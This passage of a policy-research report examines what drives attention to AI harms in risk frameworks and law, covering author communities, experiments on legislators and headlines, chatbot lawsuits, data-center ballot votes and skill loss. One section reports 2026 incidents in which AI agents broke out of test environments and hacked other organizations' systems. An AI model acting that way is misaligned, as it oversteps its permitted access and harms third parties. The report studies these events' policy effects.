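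Slattery and colleagues warn that a starting framework acts as a "lens" on everything coded with it. Their later revisions limited this effect. Their second classification, of how risks arise, came from a different tradition. They adapted it from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of how AI could become dangerous and kept its division between risks before and after deployment. The number of citations was again one reason for the choice.

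A community can also influence the collection through expert suggestions, because people tend to recommend work by colleagues. Only 9 of 78 later suggestions passed screening between March and December 2025. But the screening criteria concern the type of document, so they would not stop one community from supplying most of the qualifying frameworks.

Some members of the team wrote frameworks in the collection. Peter Slattery and Risto Uuk, for example, co-wrote one of the only two frameworks that mention AI welfare. That framework belongs in the collection under the team's rules, but the overlap shows that the count for a rare harm may reflect the work of very few people.

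### Where the authors work

Slattery and colleagues recorded the country of each framework's corresponding author. Of the 74 frameworks, 22 came from the United States, 15 from the United Kingdom (including one listed under Scotland), 11 from China and 8 from Germany. Only one came from Latin America (Brazil), and none came from Africa. Similarly, only 42 of the 4,226 conference papers on ethics that Silva studied are mainly about the Global South or decolonial perspectives.

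China is the only country outside Europe and North America with enough frameworks for even a rough comparison.

| Harm | China-based frameworks, of 11 | All frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable performance | 9 (82%) | 56% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 8 (73%) | 33% |
| False or misleading information | 8 (73%) | 37% |
| Concentration of power and benefits | 2 (18%) | 41% |
| Environmental harm | 0 (0%) | 38% |

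The environmental gap could be due to chance. Eleven frameworks drawn at random from the 72 with codable risks would all omit environmental harm only about three times in 1,000, but across 24 subdomains, at least one large gap is much more likely to occur by chance.

The type of document may explain more than the country does. At least six of the 11 China-based frameworks are surveys or tests of language models, which mostly concern what a model writes. Three similar documents, two from the American benchmark group MLCommons and one from a Singaporean government agency, also include toxic content and false information and omit environmental harm. This explanation is weaker for TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which covers 15 subdomains but not the environment.

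The collection includes only English documents, so its China-based frameworks may have been written for foreign readers. Frameworks written for a domestic audience could list different harms. A fair comparison would need documents in several languages, matched by purpose, and coders who could add categories for harms missing from the existing taxonomy.

### Linking authors to the harms they list

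None of these studies compares who writes risk frameworks with the harms the frameworks list. Roytburg and Miller show who writes with whom, and Silva and Strauss and colleagues show what people publish. The Repository's public tables provide much of the data needed to link researchers' communities to the contents of frameworks. One table gives each framework's authors, country and type of institution, and another marks the subdomains the framework covers.

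One crude way to compare the communities is by the words in framework titles. Nine frameworks with codable risks have "ethics" or "ethical" in the title, and ten have "safety". Discrimination appears in six of the nine and seven of the ten. AI systems with conflicting goals appear in five of the nine and six of the ten. The two groups cover these risks at almost the same rates, which counts against a strong version of the hypothesis. But titles are a poor guide to communities. Weidinger and colleagues used "ethical" in the title of their 2021 taxonomy and "safety" in a 2023 title, and several of the "safety" documents are tests for offensive or false text.

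A better study would look up each author's earlier papers, as well as which frameworks cite one another. It could then compare the harms in every pair of frameworks with a standard measure of overlap:

overlap = subdomains in both frameworks ÷ subdomains in either framework

Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 and 2023 taxonomies share 13 of 15 subdomains, an overlap of 0.87. The 2023 taxonomy has much less in common with *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a paper from the same year, although Nahema Marchal co-wrote both and the paper's first author, Toby Shevlane, also worked at Google DeepMind. That paper covers only two subdomains, and only one of them, on weapons and cyberattacks, is in the 2023 taxonomy, for an overlap of 1/16, or 0.06. A shared employer and a shared author therefore do not guarantee similar lists. The difference may come from the communities of the other authors, or from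 the second paper's focus on extreme risks.

The analysis would therefore have to compare frameworks with similar purposes and dates. If pairs linked by shared authors or citations had more harms in common than unlinked pairs, the researchers could shuffle the harm lists among comparable frameworks many times to see how often chance produced as large a difference. To test for copying, they could check whether frameworks that cite Weidinger and colleagues include more of the 13 inherited subdomains than similar frameworks that do not. Shared wording would be stronger evidence of copying, because two groups can independently notice the same harm but are unlikely to describe it in the same unusual phrase.

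## Experiments and events that shifted attention

Comparing existing documents can show that coverage is associated with a legal precedent, a test or a group of authors, but it can rarely show which came first or why. Experiments can give better evidence of cause. Researchers can't randomly assign events such as a death or the construction of a data center, but they can randomly vary what people read about AI and see which readers take notice.

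### Emails to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States about AI (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). They sent the emails in late 2021 and randomly assigned each office one of six versions (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024).

The emails combined three kinds of content with two ways of framing AI. Some told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. One frame emphasized technological competition, and the other emphasized ethics. A story about competition might be about the rivalry between the United States and China. The ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The emails also invited legislators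 to a webinar that December. An office counted as engaged if somebody there clicked a link, registered for the webinar or attended it.

Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. These increases are relative, so if 10 percent of the control group had engaged, the rates would be 12.8 percent for expert information and 13.4 percent for stories. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories worked as well as expert information, but not better. The ethical frame engaged legislators as much as the competitive one, regardless of party. Engagement was higher in well-resourced legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy.

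This result is evidence against the idea that legislators only take an interest in AI when someone presents it as an economic or strategic contest. Federal documents mention races between developers or states almost three times as often as discrimination, and the result makes lack of interest in ethical harms a less convincing explanation for that difference. Lack of interest could still explain it, because the experiment involved state legislators and took place a year before ChatGPT came out. Clicking a link also takes almost no effort, so an office may read about a wrongful arrest and still do nothing about facial recognition.

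The experiment compared two broad frames rather than 24 harms, and the ethical frame had a ready example with a named victim. The results can't show how legislators would have responded to an email about AI systems colluding with one another.

Research on other subjects suggests that stories can fail or even backfire. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes trials in which researchers emailed legislators about substance use. Legislators clicked on the fact sheet more often when senders described their own experience or motives, but opened and answered the emails less often when the story was about somebody else. The story of Robert Williams was also about somebody else, so the results are not fully consistent, though the topics and senders differed. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy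 Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies, so getting legislators' attention does not guarantee their votes.

### Headlines about existential risk

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the ethics researchers' objection that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, and nobody took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June 2024, had 4,800 Americans.

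In each experiment, participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

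If the distraction argument is right, people who read about existential risk should give lower ratings to immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed those ratings. The last column gives the *P* value (the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference), adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

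| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

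Only one of the seven estimates is negative, and it narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. It did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one per category. The headlines did raise the capability rating for existential risk, as intended, by 0.28 and 0.25 points on the five-point scale. Participants in all groups still considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

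Reading a few alarming headlines therefore doesn't seem to make ordinary people care much less about present harms. The experiments don't settle whether existential risk displaces other harms in risk frameworks. Survey respondents can rate every harm highly, but a company policy or a committee's schedule has limited room. The experiments also measured attitudes right after a single exposure, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

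The argument that existential risk distracts from other harms fits American federal documents poorly. Only 6 percent of them mention AI systems with conflicting goals, the subdomain closest to the usual existential worry. The argument is more plausible for company policies, which concentrate on catastrophes.

A third experiment, not about AI, supports the claim that news coverage itself draws attention. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, 48 mostly small American media outlets agreed to publish articles on approved subjects on dates the researchers chose at random. Over the following week, Twitter users wrote 13,166 more posts in the broad policy areas the articles covered. The increase equaled about 63 percent of one ordinary day's volume, or roughly 9 percent per day if spread evenly over the week. Because the dates were random, the articles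 can't simply have been following a rise in public interest. A lawsuit or an accident may therefore affect the agenda partly through the coverage it gets, regardless of what it reveals about the size of the harm.

### Chatbots and minors

In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to artificial characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California who had died that April sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Parents from both families testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September.

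Legislation followed quickly. New York adopted a law in May 2025 that requires operators of AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they aren't talking to a human. California's SB 243, which state senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2025 and Governor Gavin Newsom signed that October, imposes similar duties. It also adds protections for minors, including reminders to take a break, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. Although the deaths may explain why California acted, they can't explain why Newsom on the same day vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors altogether.

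This history has all the features that research on advocacy would predict. The victims were identifiable children with families, each lawsuit gave reporters a dated event and documents to quote, and the parents campaigned for new rules. But the legal-precedent hypothesis would also have predicted rapid action, because the harm fit existing law unusually well. Courts already knew how to handle a wrongful death claim, with a victim, an injury, a defendant and a remedy.

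DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy included the general problem, harm from people relying too much on conversational systems, two years before the first of these lawsuits. The lawsuits seem to have had little effect on how widely frameworks cover it, since the share of the Repository's frameworks that mention overreliance hardly changed between the 2025 and 2026 editions. Companies didn't add it to their policies on severe risks either. The rules did become more detailed, but most of that detail is in separate statutes about companion chatbots.

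The separation continued in 2026. That September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a coalition's letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), which listed the minimum the coalition would accept in a federal law on advanced AI. The list covers binding standards, independent audits and the right of states to go further. Additional safety requirements for children's chatbots appear only among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention", although Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, signed the letter.

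### Data centers

Opposition to data centers grew without any comparable tragedy. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) traces much of it to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution challenged the lack of public oversight and the pollution from a facility owned by Elon Musk's xAI. By the autumn of 2026, the complaint had spread far beyond environmental groups. Jamil Davis, who organizes voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers at almost every door.

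On November 3, 2026, communities in ten states voted on data centers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures to restrict construction. Late that night, 33 restrictive measures had passed or were leading, according to Times Republican's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026). The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota. Overall, Mahoney reports, 77 percent of voters rejected data center development.

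Those results are lopsided partly because of where the votes took place. Citizens rather than elected officials started more than half of the measures, and people are more likely to collect signatures in towns where opposition is already strong. The 77 percent is therefore not an estimate of national opinion. The measures also varied in force. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker of the results, includes outright bans, caps on electricity demand, zoning votes, and advisory questions that only gauge residents' opinions.

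No single event explains the timing. Victims were hard to single out, since anyone who pays an electricity bill could feel like one. But the data centers were visible, and residents had an organized campaign and a decision they could influence, such as a rezoning request. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI among voters' concerns. Fairness was another concern. A community organizer in Texas, quoted in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), said rural voters saw the same politicians closing schools and "giving billions to data centers". James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat in Texas, had called for ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which may cost almost $3.3 billion.

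Hardly any of this reached AI risk frameworks. The share of the Repository's frameworks that mention environmental harm did not change between the 2025 and 2026 editions. The count of federal documents ended before the votes. Even a new count of AI documents would probably miss the ballot measures, because a limit on how many megawatts a building may use is a land-use rule regardless of what its computers are used for.

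Someone who judged public concern by AI risk frameworks would therefore have missed one of the largest popular movements against the AI industry. But the votes don't fully make up for the gap in the frameworks. The Repository defines environmental harm by energy use, materials and carbon emissions, while voters worried about their bills and neighborhoods. A town that turns away a data center protects its own water supply, but if the developer builds in the next county, total emissions may not fall. The vote also doesn't require any company to publish how much energy its models use.

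### Unintended actions by AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks on their own, often with internet access. In mid-2026, companies disclosed cases in which agents had done things nobody asked them to do, including breaking into other organizations' computers. Comparing documents from before and after that summer gives a rough idea of how the incidents affected American legislation.

On June 4, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft that would have blocked certain state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about advanced AI. Roll Call described the draft as one of a growing number of AI proposals in Congress, so attention was already rising.

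By September 16, the coalition whose letter ARI published was citing "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" as grounds for binding federal standards. Its members included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, all founded well before the incidents. Congress had not yet passed anything. A day later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

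*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that on October 7 Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer also cited recent incidents. The three representatives released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

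*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This provision closely fits the incidents because it would give a company that suffers a break-in a party to hold responsible. The law already recognizes the company's injury, but the company usually has no contract with the developer whose agent broke in, and it may struggle to show that anyone at the developer intended the act or should have prevented it.

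The other sections go well beyond liability. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. In June, the main feature of a bipartisan draft had been blocking state laws, but neither this draft nor the two competing bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

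The incidents were a likely cause of the change, judging by the sponsors' own words, but the November elections were another. The Democrats won control of Congress, and candidates had seen how voters felt about data centers. Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act four weeks before election day, so the interest in liability did not depend on the result, though an approaching election can also motivate politicians.

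The victims in this history were mostly companies, which are less sympathetic than children. The organized groups already had their demands ready, and the incidents gave them a problem to attach those demands to, as Kingdon's theory would predict. Many risk frameworks already included loss of control or conflicting goals, so the harm was not new to them. The incidents mainly changed the debate about who should pay.

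The incidents had a similar effect in Europe, although the EU had dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that they intensified a debate over who is responsible when a system causes harm, even during testing, and that there were renewed calls for legislation. An incident can evidently revive a proposal that lawmakers had abandoned, but neither side of the Atlantic had enacted the liability proposals by early December.

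### A harm without an event

No comparable event has drawn attention to the gradual loss of human agency, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer make them well. Evidence for at least one part of it is growing. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to spot growths that can become cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centers introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterward. The study was not a randomized trial, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the drop.

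A patient whose doctor misses a growth for this reason is harmed but will probably never find out. Nobody can tell which of the missed growths the doctor would have found with more practice, so patients have nobody in particular to sue and newspapers have no specific event to report. These patients also have no association of their own.

About a third of the Repository's frameworks mention loss of human agency, much the same share as for overreliance. But lawmakers have not passed a wave of statutes on lost skills like the one on companion chatbots. The closest provision in recent legislation is a clause in the SAFE AI Act draft that would let the government require companies to maintain "meaningful human oversight" as they develop advanced models. The clause covers AI research inside a few companies, not doctors or other people who rely on AI at work, and the bill's sponsors were responding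 to a different problem.

The contrast suggests that skill loss may lack rules because no event drew attention to it, but this harm differs in other ways too. The evidence is more recent, courts have no established claim for a lost skill, and a slow decline is harder to test for than a dangerous reply. Any one of these differences could explain the lack of rules on its own.

### Events that changed nothing

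A more serious weakness is that all three histories are cases in which attention rose. It isn't surprising that something dramatic or well organized came before the rise, and we can't tell from them how often similar events change nothing.

Suppose that 200 serious AI incidents occur and new rules follow five of them. A researcher who starts with the five rules and looks backward will find an incident before every one, but starting with all 200 incidents would show that only 2.5 percent were followed by a rule. If lawmakers also adopted rules for 2.5 percent of comparable harms that had no incident, the incidents would not have made rules more likely.

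In a fair study, researchers would draw incidents at random from a database before anyone knew what followed. They would record whether each incident had a named victim, how much news coverage it got and whether a group had already drafted a remedy, then check for new rules two years later. They would still need a comparison for harms that no database records. Eisensee and Strömberg's approach could then help separate the effect of an incident from the effect of its publicity.
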